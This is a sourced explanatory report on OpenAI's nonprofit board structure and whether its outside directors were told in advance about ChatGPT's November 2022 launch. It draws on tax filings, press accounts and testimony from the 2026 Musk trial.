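# How OpenAI's Board Learned of the ChatGPT Launch, and What a Nonprofit Board Should Be Told Beforehand

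## What was OpenAI's board in November 2022, and what was it supposed to oversee?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. On 30 November 2022 it released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions and requests in conversation, free to the public. A nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc., then controlled the business that built and sold the company's models. The nonprofit's board had nine directors, three of them OpenAI executives and six from outside the company.

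In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of the six, said that nobody had told the board about ChatGPT in advance and that it learned of the release on Twitter. She and another former director, Shivon Zilis, gave similar accounts under oath in May 2026. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT was a low-key research preview, an early public release to gather feedback, and that it was built on a model that had already been available for months. How much this matters depends on what the directors' job was and how they normally got news of the business.

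### How a nonprofit came to control a business

A nonprofit corporation can earn money, employ people and own companies, but it has no shareholders, and its income must serve the purpose in its founding document. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk launched OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015. Its certificate of incorporation, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities, gives the purpose as funding the "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology was to benefit the public, and the certificate rules out private gain.

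OpenAI's later Charter, its statement of principles, narrows this to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company uses the term to mean systems that are generally smarter than people and better than them at most economically valuable work.

Donations could not pay for that. In a court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) said that GPT-3, its 2020 language model, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever estimated that they would need $10 billion to reach AGI. The filing is one side's argument in a lawsuit, but the company also gave the need for capital as its reason at the time. Nobody could invest in the nonprofit, since it had no shares to sell and could not pay out profits.

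The board therefore approved a second entity, OpenAI LP, which OpenAI (2019) announced that March as a "capped-profit" company. It was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the enterprise and the limited partners, here the investors and employees, share in the profits but do not run it. The general partner was a small company called OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit controlled. The nonprofit's nine directors thus had authority, through OpenAI GP LLC, over the partnership that employed most of the staff.

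The cap worked as a ceiling on each investor's return. For the first round OpenAI set it at 100 times the sum invested, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and, according to the Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, got no seat on the nonprofit's board. (The arrangement has since changed. Under OpenAI's *Our structure*, in force since October 2025, the nonprofit is the OpenAI Foundation, which holds ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation and appoints its directors.)

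In an ordinary company, shareholders can vote directors out. OpenAI's investors had no such vote, and they signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their money. The 2019 announcement calls this duty the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation". A fiduciary must put another's interests ahead of their own. The for-profit's later operating agreement kept similar wording. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes a clause giving duty to the mission and the Charter "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

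Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

OpenAI designed this structure before it had a product for the general public. In the 2019 announcement, it said it had around 100 employees and was "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". By August 2021 it was offering models to developers through an application programming interface, which lets other companies' software use a model. OpenAI had not designed the structure around consumer launches, and the founding papers don't mention them.

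### The nine directors

| Director | Position | Joined the board | Left the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | December 2015 | 17 November 2023 (later returned) |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI co-founder and executive; chairman of the board | 2017 | 17 November 2023 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | By March 2019, probably 2017 | 29 November 2023 |
| Reid Hoffman | Partner at the venture capital firm Greylock; co-founder of LinkedIn | March 2018 | 6 February 2023 |
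| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, the question-and-answer site | 24 April 2018 | Still serving |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur and AI educator | November 2018 | 29 November 2023 |
| Shivon Zilis | Worked for Musk's companies Tesla, Neuralink and SpaceX | 2020 | 25 February 2023 |
| Will Hurd | Former Republican congressman and CIA officer | 3 May 2021 | 31 May 2023 |
| Helen Toner | Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 8 September 2021 | 29 November 2023 |

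The list of members comes from OpenAI's tax filings, which an officer signs under penalty of perjury. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 names these nine and reports nine voting directors at the end of the year, six of them independent. All nine also appear in the 2021 filing, as extracted on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, and the earliest departure listed in the 2023 return is Hoffman's, in February 2023. So all nine were on the board when ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022.

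The start dates are less firm. Several come from *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which Loeber pieced together from archived web pages, LinkedIn profiles and filings the day after Altman's dismissal in November 2023. OpenAI's March 2019 announcement listed Zilis as a director, but its return for that year lists Sue Yoon and not Zilis. Zilis first appears in the 2020 return and gave 2020 as her start year in court, so the announcement was probably wrong about her. Sutskever's start date is also unclear, because the announcement listed him as a board member but filings up to 2021 list him as research director, which is not a board seat.

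The sources also disagree about when some members left. OpenAI's 2023 return dates Altman's and Brockman's exits to 19 November, but most accounts say the board removed them on 17 November. Loeber dates Zilis's and Hurd's departures some weeks later than the return does. None of the disputed dates is close to the launch.

The tax form can count directors as "independent" even if they have ties to the industry. Zilis and Hurd each received $75,000 in 2022 from an organisation related to the nonprofit, while the other four outside directors received nothing. Hoffman's charitable foundation had invested in OpenAI LP. Zilis had children with Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018. According to Local News Matters' report on the 2026 trial of Musk's suit against Altman and OpenAI, Zilis said she told Altman and Brockman about the children in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to publish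 the fact, and the board considered her position and let her stay. She also testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI board work with Musk. A chief executive might have ordinary reasons to be careful about sharing commercial secrets with directors like these. Still, they were directors, and the board had chosen to keep Zilis after considering her ties to Musk, the most delicate of these connections, a few months before ChatGPT launched.

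Altman, one of the board's three insiders, ran the company that released ChatGPT, so at least one director knew about the launch. Toner's claim that the board was not told must therefore mean either that the outside directors did not know or that nobody had raised the launch with the board as a body.

### Overseeing and managing

A corporation's board of directors holds final authority but exercises very little of it directly. It appoints a chief executive to manage the corporation, which includes hiring people, setting priorities, signing contracts, and deciding what to release and when. The board oversees the chief executive by judging whether he is managing well and in the service of the right purpose, and replacing him if he is not. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, described this division in similar terms to the jury in the Musk trial, Piedmont Exedra reported. Musk's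 lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but on this point he was describing standard doctrine, and OpenAI's own rules divide the roles the same way.

Those rules are the bylaws the nonprofit adopted in January 2016. They give the board all the corporation's powers, to use "directly or, if delegated, under the ultimate direction of the Board". The president, who is also the chief executive, supervises and directs the business "subject to control of the Board". The directors were also the corporation's only members, and only members could elect or remove a director, so no outsider could overrule them. The bylaws limit the board to seven people, but it had nine by 2022, so the directors must have amended that clause and may have amended others, including those described here.

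The 2016 bylaws require a vote on some decisions, including a sale of substantially all the assets, a merger, dissolution, top executives' pay and changes to the bylaws. They do not require one for product releases. In practice, large deals also reached the board. Zilis testified about a proposed energy purchase from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. The two men disclosed that interest and did not vote. Zilis voted for the 2023 agreement under which Microsoft invested $10 billion.

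OpenAI's purpose concerned the effect of its technology on the public, and the public encounters that technology when it is released. This gave the board a reason to oversee even a new chatbot, which looks like management's business. In its 2022 tax return, OpenAI said that the nonprofit "governs and oversees all activities through its board", and listed ChatGPT under that heading as one of the year's seven milestones. This general description sets out no procedure for particular launches, but it makes it hard to argue that ChatGPT lay outside the board's oversight.

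### What a part-time board can know

The same return estimates that the six outside directors each spent about three hours a week on the nonprofit, with McCauley spending another three on related organisations. It lists Altman, Brockman and Sutskever at five hours each for the nonprofit and 35 for the related organisations. These figures are rough, but the imbalance is real and is normal for boards, whose outside directors learn about a company mostly from what its managers choose to show them.

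Meetings are the board's formal channel for information. The 2016 bylaws require only one a year, though the president or any two directors can call a special meeting on 48 hours' notice by telephone or electronic message. The notice must give the date, place and time, but need not give the subject. Management usually sends papers before a meeting, so it also has a large influence on which subjects come up. Between meetings, directors get their information mainly from the chief executive, in calls and messages. The bylaws protect directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them, which makes sense only if the officers' reports are reasonably full. McCauley similarly testified, according to Piedmont Exedra, that the structure depended on the organisation's leadership keeping the board informed.

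Staff can go around the chief executive to the board, at some risk to themselves. OpenAI had no written whistleblower policy in 2022. It told the tax authorities that it would adopt one in a coming "governance update", and it reported having one the next year. The board also had few nonprofit staff to ask, since the nonprofit reported only two employees for 2022. A director could inspect the corporation's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the role, but that right, though strong on paper, helps little with a product the director has never heard of.

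### Notice, consultation and approval

A chief executive can involve a board in a decision in several ways. *Advance notice* means telling the directors before the decision takes effect, without asking for their consent. *Consultation* means asking for their views while the plan can still change, but leaving the decision to the chief executive. *Approval* means that the decision cannot take effect until the board, or one of its committees, has agreed.

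OpenAI's handling of its tax returns is a small example of directors going from approving a document to only being notified of it. The full board reviewed and approved the 2022 return. The audit committee approved the 2023 return, and the other directors received a copy before filing. Those directors could no longer block the return by withholding a vote, but they could still read it in time to object.

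For a chatbot, approval would have meant a vote before the launch date. Consultation might have meant a message in early November describing the plan and inviting objections. Notice would have required only a short email, and the former directors complain that they did not receive even that.

Advance notice matters to directors because they can act on it. Under the 2016 rules, any two of them could have called a meeting, five of the nine would have made a quorum, and a majority of those present could have told Altman to wait. Outside directors outnumbered insiders six to three. But the rules also required 48 hours' notice of a meeting unless every director waived it, so an email on the eve of the launch would have come too late for the board to meet beforehand without those waivers.

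## How was ChatGPT released, and what did OpenAI expect of it?

OpenAI's executives ordered the release of ChatGPT in the middle of November 2022, about two weeks before it went public. Staff had already worked on versions of the chatbot for much of that year, and the company had put it aside at least once. Almost all the evidence about the weeks before the launch comes from people at OpenAI who talked to reporters later, some anonymously and others on the record once ChatGPT was famous. Their accounts mostly agree on dates but not on who made the decision.

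### The plan before November

OpenAI's interest in chat grew out of WebGPT, a December 2021 project that searched the internet and wrote answers. The researchers liked its conversational format and gave GPT-3.5 a similar one, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), for which four of the product's builders gave interviews. OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference in 2022, but it drew almost no interest.

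Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, said on Rachitsky's podcast in August 2025 (*Nick Turley*) that OpenAI decided it wanted a consumer product around the time GPT-4 finished training. Its existing product served developers. Every change to a model broke the applications that customers had built on it, and users' complaints reached OpenAI only through those customers. So a group of volunteers held a hackathon using GPT-4. They made a bot that joined meetings and a tool for writing code, but the people who tried these kept wanting to use them for other things. After a couple of months of prototypes, the volunteers settled on something open-ended.

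Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in the autumn and then revived it, according to a February 2023 Forbes article that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog.

The outside directors may have known about the general idea. GeekWire reported in 2026, from filings in Musk's lawsuit, that Altman has said the board "had been talking for months" about building a chat product. But until mid-November, there was no imminent launch of a particular chatbot to tell them about.

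OpenAI was then focused on GPT-4, which was much stronger than the model behind ChatGPT. Three people with knowledge of the company told the New York Times columnist Roose that OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, after months of testing, along with a few chatbots (*How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, 2023).

### The order to launch

In mid-November, Roose wrote, an executive announced that "Chat with GPT-3.5" would be released to the public for free in two weeks. The news confused some employees, who had spent the year preparing for GPT-4. The launch came 13 days later, which would put the announcement on about 17 November. The Verge also places the final decision two weeks before the end of the month. Turley remembers a shorter period. He told Rachitsky that he had said "In 10 days, we're going to ship this thing", though he may have been counting from a later moment. Either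 way, OpenAI had between ten days and two weeks before the launch, including Thanksgiving.

Accounts differ on who made the decision. Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, two researchers on the project, told The Verge that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the research side, had the deciding vote, and that he and Altman pushed for an early release. In Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), Altman gives the order himself. Roose attributed the change of plan to "top executives". These accounts can all be true, since a chief executive can order a product while a senior researcher decides whether it is ready. None of them includes a vote or a discussion by the board.

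The accounts also differ on the reason for the hurry. Roose's sources said some executives feared rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4. In the Reuters article, which Inside Retail reprinted, four people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing one. The Atlantic wrote on ChatGPT's third anniversary that Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market (reproduced in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*).

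Staff who have spoken under their own names put more weight on learning. Turley said that the team wanted to see what people would use an assistant for and couldn't work this out in advance. Roose's sources also said that feedback on the old model would help improve the new one. The reports about rivals rest on anonymous sources, and some of the same people may have spoken to more than one outlet. But the reports come from separate reporting more than three years apart, and nobody who was there appears to have contradicted them, so OpenAI probably wanted both to learn from users and to get ahead of rivals.

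OpenAI had reasonable grounds for waiting. GPT-4 would have made a better chatbot, and Kim and Fedus recalled that some colleagues wanted something more polished. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a language model for scientific work, after three days of public use because it generated false research.

If executives had considered the release trivial, they would have had little reason to worry about a rival releasing a chatbot first. Most likely, they feared losing the industry's attention before GPT-4 came out and did not expect the general public to take an interest. Even so, they knew in mid-November that they had changed the company's release plan partly because of what a competitor might do.

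### Two weeks of preparation

The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. Kim told The Verge that much of the system already existed but that nobody had tested its security, so the team concentrated on red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's work on making models do what people want, said that staff and outside groups tried to break the model and that trusted users with early access gave feedback.

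Schulman told Heaven that the chief worry was the model's tendency to make things up. OpenAI judged ChatGPT by whether it was more accurate and safer than the language models people could already use. It seemed "a bit more factual and safe", he said, "according to our limited evaluations". Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the team had not thought of it as a completely new risk. The staff responsible therefore did look at safety quickly before the launch, and concluded that the standard they had used for earlier models was good enough.

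It is less clear how many other employees knew. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that the launch was so low-key that many employees who were not directly involved, "including those in safety functions", did not realise it had happened (quoted in Willison, 2023). Their article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to *The Saga at OpenAI*, an interview with Hao (Hendrix, 2023).

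This seems to conflict with Leike's statement that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model". He was probably speaking loosely, since the launch post, OpenAI (2022), credited nearly 90 people, including Leike and Agarwal, and Altman put the staff at around 375 a few months later. An employee could also have tried the chatbot in November without noticing the day it went live. According to the Atlantic passage on Briefly, managers had told staff not to frame it as a product launch, so there was no reason for a big internal announcement.

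The Atlantic's finding makes it more plausible that any failure to tell the board was innocent, since a company that hardly told its own staff might not think of telling its directors. But it also means that an outside director who had asked a contact in one of the safety teams what was coming might have learned nothing.

OpenAI did give Microsoft a few weeks' notice that public testing would start, according to a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report summarised in Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses*. The news surprised Microsoft, which was already using OpenAI's technology to test its own chatbot for its search engine, Bing, according to The Decoder's summary of the same report. Some Microsoft executives had "misgivings about the timing", in the Journal's words, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Launched Bing Chatbot Despite OpenAI Warning It Wasn't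 Ready*.

Notice of "a few weeks" is hard to reconcile with a schedule of ten to fourteen days. The Journal's sources may have rounded up, or OpenAI may have told Microsoft about a likely release before making the final decision. If the phrase is even roughly right, Microsoft found out at about the same time as OpenAI's own employees, or earlier. All these summaries rely on one newspaper report based on unnamed insiders, and none identifies who at Microsoft was told, or what they were told.

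Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, knew about the release in advance, and OpenAI had good reasons to keep it informed. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on Microsoft's computers, and since the summer the two companies had been negotiating the $10 billion investment Microsoft made in January 2023. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that Altman had told her a revenue target of $100 million for 2022 was important for continued funding from Microsoft, GeekWire reported. No source ties the ChatGPT launch to that target, and a free product would not have helped to meet it. But OpenAI was under pressure to make sales when it released ChatGPT as a research preview.

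### What people inside knew on 29 November

Mark Chen, later OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a 2025 episode of the company's podcast that there was "a real decision the night before" about whether to launch ChatGPT at all. Chen recalled that Sutskever had asked the model ten hard questions and found only about five of the answers acceptable. At about the same time, the team changed the name from "Chat with GPT-3.5" to ChatGPT.

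Altman had pushed for the release, Brockman is credited in the launch post, and Sutskever tested the model. All three insiders on the board therefore almost certainly knew about ChatGPT before the public did, but this does not establish whether the six outside directors knew.

Expectations at OpenAI were low. Some employees had started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, one of them told The Atlantic. The Verge describes an internal Slack poll in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000. When someone suggested a million, colleagues replied that this was wildly optimistic.

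The two accounts may describe the same contest. If so, they conflict about the highest guess, unless the person who said a million never placed a bet. The Atlantic's account comes from a single employee and The Verge's from interviews two years after the event, so neither is reliable on that detail. In both, staff generally expected tens of thousands of users.

Senior people were no more excited. Brockman told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it". Turley planned to launch before the holidays, come back to study the data and then wind the service down. Roose reported that some employees thought a chatbot made from an ageing model might be boring. Meta's BlenderBot, released some months earlier, had flopped.

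A few signs suggested that ChatGPT might be popular. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, had been a hit with consumers that summer, and had also set off arguments about pornography and propaganda. About 50 friends and relatives of the team had access to ChatGPT in a private test, and Fedus recalled that roughly a tenth of them used it every day, which looked like weak interest at the time. But two of the testers, both company founders, used it for 12 to 16 hours a day, according to Kim. Schulman said afterwards that he had expected ChatGPT to gain a following, but not a mainstream one.

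At least one person at OpenAI raised the possibility of a very large response to ChatGPT, and colleagues laughed it off. No named executive or researcher has claimed to have predicted the actual response.

OpenAI's behaviour at the time supports later claims that ChatGPT's success surprised the company. Those claims deserve some suspicion, because surprise makes a good story and is convenient for a company accused of not telling its board. But OpenAI launched just before the holidays, when staff would be away, left out saved conversation history although the team expected users to want it, and had not secured enough computing capacity for even a moderate success. Turley said on OpenAI's podcast that the company ran out of graphics processors and database connections, and that "nothing was really set up to run a product".

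Although people at OpenAI expected few users, they knew that evening that anyone with an internet connection would be able to talk to one of its models for free, whereas the company had offered earlier models of this kind mainly to developers. They also knew that the model made things up and that a determined user could get round its refusals. Kim told The Verge that the team expected either total indifference or active contempt from the public, and they had just seen Galactica met with contempt. Executives knew, too, that GPT-4 was nearly ready and that they had moved this release ahead of it. Altman could have emailed all of this to the directors on 29 November without knowing how popular ChatGPT would become.

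### After the launch

The announcement on 30 November consisted of a blog post and a few messages from Altman on Twitter. OpenAI wrote in the post that it wanted "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses", and listed the model's faults at some length. Altman called ChatGPT "an early demo of what's possible" and "very much a research release". The description "low-key" came from staff and does not appear in the post. It became a joke inside the company once it was no longer true, and employees had it printed on laptop stickers.

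Users in Japan overloaded the servers within hours, while the researchers slept. Turley first thought the dashboard must be broken. On the second day he thought the traffic was a local craze in Japan, on the third he expected it to die away, and by the fourth he thought ChatGPT would change the world. But at the staff Christmas party, several weeks after the launch, Altman told employees that the excitement would die down, according to Andrew Mayne, the host of OpenAI's podcast, who was there.

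The figures that later became famous measure different things. The largest, 100 million, is an estimate by the web analytics firm Similarweb that Teo reported in *ChatGPT just turned one*.

| When | Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 10,000 to 50,000 | Most guesses in a staff poll | The Verge |
| Before launch | 100,000 | Highest guess in the betting pool, for the first week | The Atlantic, quoted by Willison |
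| Within five days | 1 million | Users, according to a tweet by Brockman | The Atlantic, quoted by Willison |
| December 2022 | 2 million | Users, in a tweet Brockman was asked to delete | Roose |
| Around the end of January 2023 | 6 million | Daily active users, the most the system could serve | GeekWire, from Altman's texts |
| Two months after launch | More than 30 million | Users, according to two people with knowledge of the figures | Roose |
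| Two months after launch | More than 100 million | People who visited the website, as estimated by Similarweb | Teo |

In five days, ChatGPT had ten times as many users as the highest bet had allowed for a full week. The two-month figures are further apart. Willison, writing about Roose's column in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, thought Roose's figure of 30 million was much more reliable because it came from people who had seen OpenAI's own figures, while Similarweb relies partly on data from browser extensions.

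Both figures could be roughly right. Around the end of January, Altman texted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Those people reached the website but didn't become users. Adding them to Roose's 30 million gives 80 million, which is not far from Similarweb's estimate. Roose's figure is the better measure of how many people were using ChatGPT after two months.

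Altman asked Brockman to delete the tweet about two million users and told him that boasting about such numbers was unwise, according to two people who saw the exchange. Others told Roose that Altman worried hype would bring a regulatory backlash or inflate expectations of later models.

By mid-January, Nadella was texting Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging. Altman replied that the only real reason to rush was a shortage of capacity, which was giving users a bad experience. On 1 February 2023, OpenAI introduced a $20-a-month subscription to ChatGPT, which Turley had expected to wind down after the holidays.

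## What have the former directors said about how they found out?

Three of the six outside directors have said that OpenAI did not tell the board about ChatGPT before releasing it. Helen Toner said so on a podcast in May 2024 and again in a sworn pretrial deposition. Tasha McCauley agreed with a one-word answer in her own deposition, and Shivon Zilis told the jury much the same in May 2026. It is harder to establish how they found out and what they did about it, partly because most of the testimony is public only through reporters who heard it in court.

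### The podcast

Toner spoke about the launch on *The TED AI Show* on 28 May 2024, eighteen months after it happened and six months after the board fired Altman. Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024) called the interview her fullest account to date of why the board fired him. She said that Altman had for years made the board's job difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and, in some cases, lying outright. Her first example was the launch of ChatGPT. She said "the board was not informed in advance about that" and added, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter."

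Toner's accusation is that Altman didn't tell the board about the launch. She has not said that a director asked him whether a release was coming and got a false answer. A listener could easily have taken this as an example of lying, since she had used the word just before. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked for clarification and then confirmed to his readers that Altman had withheld news of the launch from the board but had not lied about it.

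It is hard to prove that nobody told the directors about the release beforehand, but one email to them mentioning it before 30 November 2022 would disprove the claim. The reports of the trial describe no such email, although the lawsuit brought out years of OpenAI's internal messages.

Toner's "we" can only mean the outside directors, and she has direct knowledge only of what she herself was told. Her account is good evidence that nobody sent a message to the whole board, since she would have received it, but weaker evidence that Altman didn't mention the launch to another director in a phone call.

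Toner's claim is also narrower than it may sound. OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4 to the board in the summer of 2022, as Toner said in a deposition passage published by Heath (2026) in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Altman has said that the board had been talking for months about a chat product. Both are consistent with her claim, because the directors could have known a good deal about OpenAI's technology and general plans without knowing that a particular chatbot would go public at the end of November.

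### Toner's deposition

Lawyers in the Musk case questioned Toner on video in 2025. Musk's side offered the recording as evidence, and the court played most of it on the afternoon of 6 May 2026 and the rest the next morning. Reporters who listened gave different accounts of what she said about ChatGPT.

Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported on The Verge's live blog that Toner learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised that nobody had told her, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She took this as a sign that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee the company. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, gave the same account in *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

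In a different account, reported by Business Insider and quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, Toner said she first learned of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another board member whether the board knew about it.

The two versions could both be true. An employee might have asked a director about ChatGPT, the director might have passed the question on to Toner, and she might then have gone to Twitter and found the screenshots. Each reporter would have included only part of this sequence. If this happened and the employee asked before 30 November, one outside director had a hint of the launch while there was still time to ask Altman about it. None of the reports gives the date of the employee's question.

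A mix-up between two incidents is more likely. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, a third account of the same testimony, reports Toner's complaint that the board "did not know about it beforehand", but there she is referring to "ChatGPT-4", apparently meaning GPT-4. The same sentence goes on to describe her discovery that Microsoft had released a version without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed certain models. McCauley's deposition distinguishes the failure to tell the board about ChatGPT from a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without a safety review.

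Toner probably talked about the ChatGPT launch and the test in India in quick succession, and at least one reporter confused the two. The story of an employee asking a director whether the board knew fits the test in India better, because the directors had no easy way to see that test, whereas ChatGPT was widely discussed on Twitter within days. This is an inference, and a transcript could prove it wrong. Heath wrote that the court unsealed only parts of the depositions, and the passages he published from Toner's do not cover how she heard about the launch.

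For now, the Twitter version is better supported, because it matches what Toner said on the podcast two years earlier and reporters from two news organisations independently heard it in court. In both that version and Business Insider's, the news came from a source other than management.

The reports even differ by a word in Toner's best-known line. The Verge reports that she was used to a board that was not "very informed", Daily Journal prints an ellipsis in place of "very", and Piedmont Exedra omits the word. Without it, Toner seems to be describing a board that management told nothing, which is harder to reconcile with the GPT-4 demonstration than the badly informed board that "very" implies.

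### Zilis on the stand

Zilis testified on the same day, before the court played Toner's video. Asked whether she had raised concerns about Altman inside OpenAI, she said "there had been a couple of instances", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). The first was the release of ChatGPT. Robertson and colleagues quoted her as saying that she and the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" that it happened "without any semblance of board communication".

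Business Insider's version, as quoted by Slashdot, is milder: "It wasn't just me but the entire board raised concern", without the word "extreme". Zilis probably did say "extreme", since The Verge and Khaleej Times both include it. Her complaint was that nobody had told the board about the release, so the directors can't have objected beforehand. Khaleej Times could give the impression that they did, because it presents her remark as a hint of turmoil while OpenAI was preparing the release.

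Zilis said that the broad release of ChatGPT wasn't discussed with the nonprofit board, according to an entry from The Verge's live blog reposted in AIChief's *Zilis says she had concerns about Altman*. The next sentence of the entry is "This was discussed in a board meeting." If that meant the board had discussed the launch beforehand, it would contradict the previous sentence, so the writer apparently meant that the directors brought up the lack of communication at a meeting afterwards.

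If Zilis was at that meeting, the directors complained within about four months of the launch, because she left the board in late February 2023 or a few weeks later. If Reid Hoffman was there too, as "entire board" implies, they complained within ten weeks, because he left on 6 February. Minutes from that winter would be better evidence than anybody's memory of who objected, in what terms, and how Altman replied, but none have appeared in the coverage of the trial.

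Zilis's "entire board" probably refers to the six outsiders at most, since Altman is unlikely to have voiced extreme concern about his own failure to tell people. Whether all six spoke up is unknown, and the reports of Toner's testimony do not mention the meeting.

Toner's lack of surprise is compatible with Zilis's "extreme concern", since people often object to things they have come to expect. But Toner makes the board sound resigned, while Zilis makes it sound indignant. Whatever Zilis thought of how Altman had handled ChatGPT, she was still willing to support him on the largest deal the company had made, voting for the $10 billion Microsoft agreement in 2023.

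Zilis's testimony matters mainly because it places the directors' objections at a meeting in the winter of 2022–23, soon after ChatGPT launched. Toner first complained publicly after she had helped to fire Altman, so a sceptic could suspect that the directors decided only then that the launch had been objectionable. Zilis's testimony is the only evidence that they objected earlier.

### The directors who have said little or nothing

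McCauley also gave her deposition in 2025. A lawyer went through a list of incidents and asked whether each had contributed to Altman's firing. One was his "failure to inform the board prior to ChatGPT's release". In the transcript that Heath published, she answers "Yes." The lawyer's question already contained the fact, so she only had to agree. She expanded a little on some other answers, mentioning for instance that the directors had seen screenshots about a later model, but added nothing to this one. There is no record of how she personally heard about ChatGPT.

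The court played parts of her deposition on 7 May. The Mendocino Voice (2026) described her as nervous and at times halting. That day's reports quote her on what she called a culture of lying at OpenAI but do not mention the launch.

Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman and Will Hurd are not known to have said how they learned about ChatGPT. D'Angelo's account would be especially useful because he voted to remove Altman in November 2023 but stayed on the board when Altman came back, so he has less reason than most to favour either side. Toner testified that D'Angelo became a more engaged director after the GPT-4 demonstration, which makes him more likely to remember whether anyone told him about the ChatGPT launch a few months later.

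Of the outside directors, Hoffman might most plausibly have heard something privately. He had helped arrange OpenAI's first deal with Microsoft, which had notice of the release. But he had also recently co-founded Inflection, a rival AI company. In an October 2022 message that Heath quotes, Sutskever said he felt "betrayed" by this. Altman replied with points for and against Hoffman and called him "generally a good board member". A month later, Altman could have had reasons either to confide in Hoffman or to keep quiet.

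Sutskever knew about ChatGPT, because he tested the model the night before its release. Questioned on 1 October 2025, he confirms in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that he sent the board's independent directors a 52-page memo, but that was part of the later events of 2023. None of his reported testimony covers whether he told any outside director about the launch, or whether he assumed that Altman had. The same gap exists for Brockman, then the board's chairman. Any of the three insiders could have written to the outside directors, but the former directors blame Altman because he was the chief executive and, as Toner said on the podcast, their main source of information about the company.

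### How far to believe the witnesses

Zilis had strong reasons to help Musk, her employer and the father of her children. His lawyers called her as a witness and also represented her. After Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, and before she joined it, she asked him whether she should "stay close and friendly to keep information flowing" or begin to distance herself from the other founders, and he chose the first, Piedmont Exedra reported. When a lawyer asked whether passing information to Musk had been part of her job while she was on the board, she replied "Certainly not", according to California Insider (2026).

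OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy challenged Zilis's memory. Zilis said in court that she now recalled certain messages she had not recalled in her deposition, because she had since gone over the documents many times. "Your long-lost memories have since been recovered," Eddy said. When shown a text she had sent Musk about the Microsoft deal, Zilis accepted that it was there but said "it's not in my neurons".

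Eddy had a point, because someone who can't remember her own texts is not an ideal witness to what eight other people said at a meeting more than three years earlier. But Eddy does not seem to have challenged Zilis on ChatGPT. The launch is not among the subjects that Piedmont Exedra lists from the cross-examination, which include the Microsoft vote, Musk's attempts to recruit OpenAI's staff for Tesla and how much he knew about the for-profit company. Eddy may have had nothing to contradict Zilis with, or she may have preferred not to draw the jury's attention to an awkward subject that had little to do with Musk's legal claims. Eddy's silence therefore counts only slightly in Zilis's favour.

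In 2023, Zilis considered Altman a friend, and after the board fired him she sent him a sympathetic message saying she had no idea what was going on. She had left the board months earlier and had no part in the decision, so she has no need to justify it.

Toner has a stake in how Altman's conduct is judged, because each failure of his that she can point to makes her decision to remove him look better. On 16 November 2023, she, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed the document removing him, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). Within days, most of the staff had threatened to quit, Altman was back and Toner was off the board.

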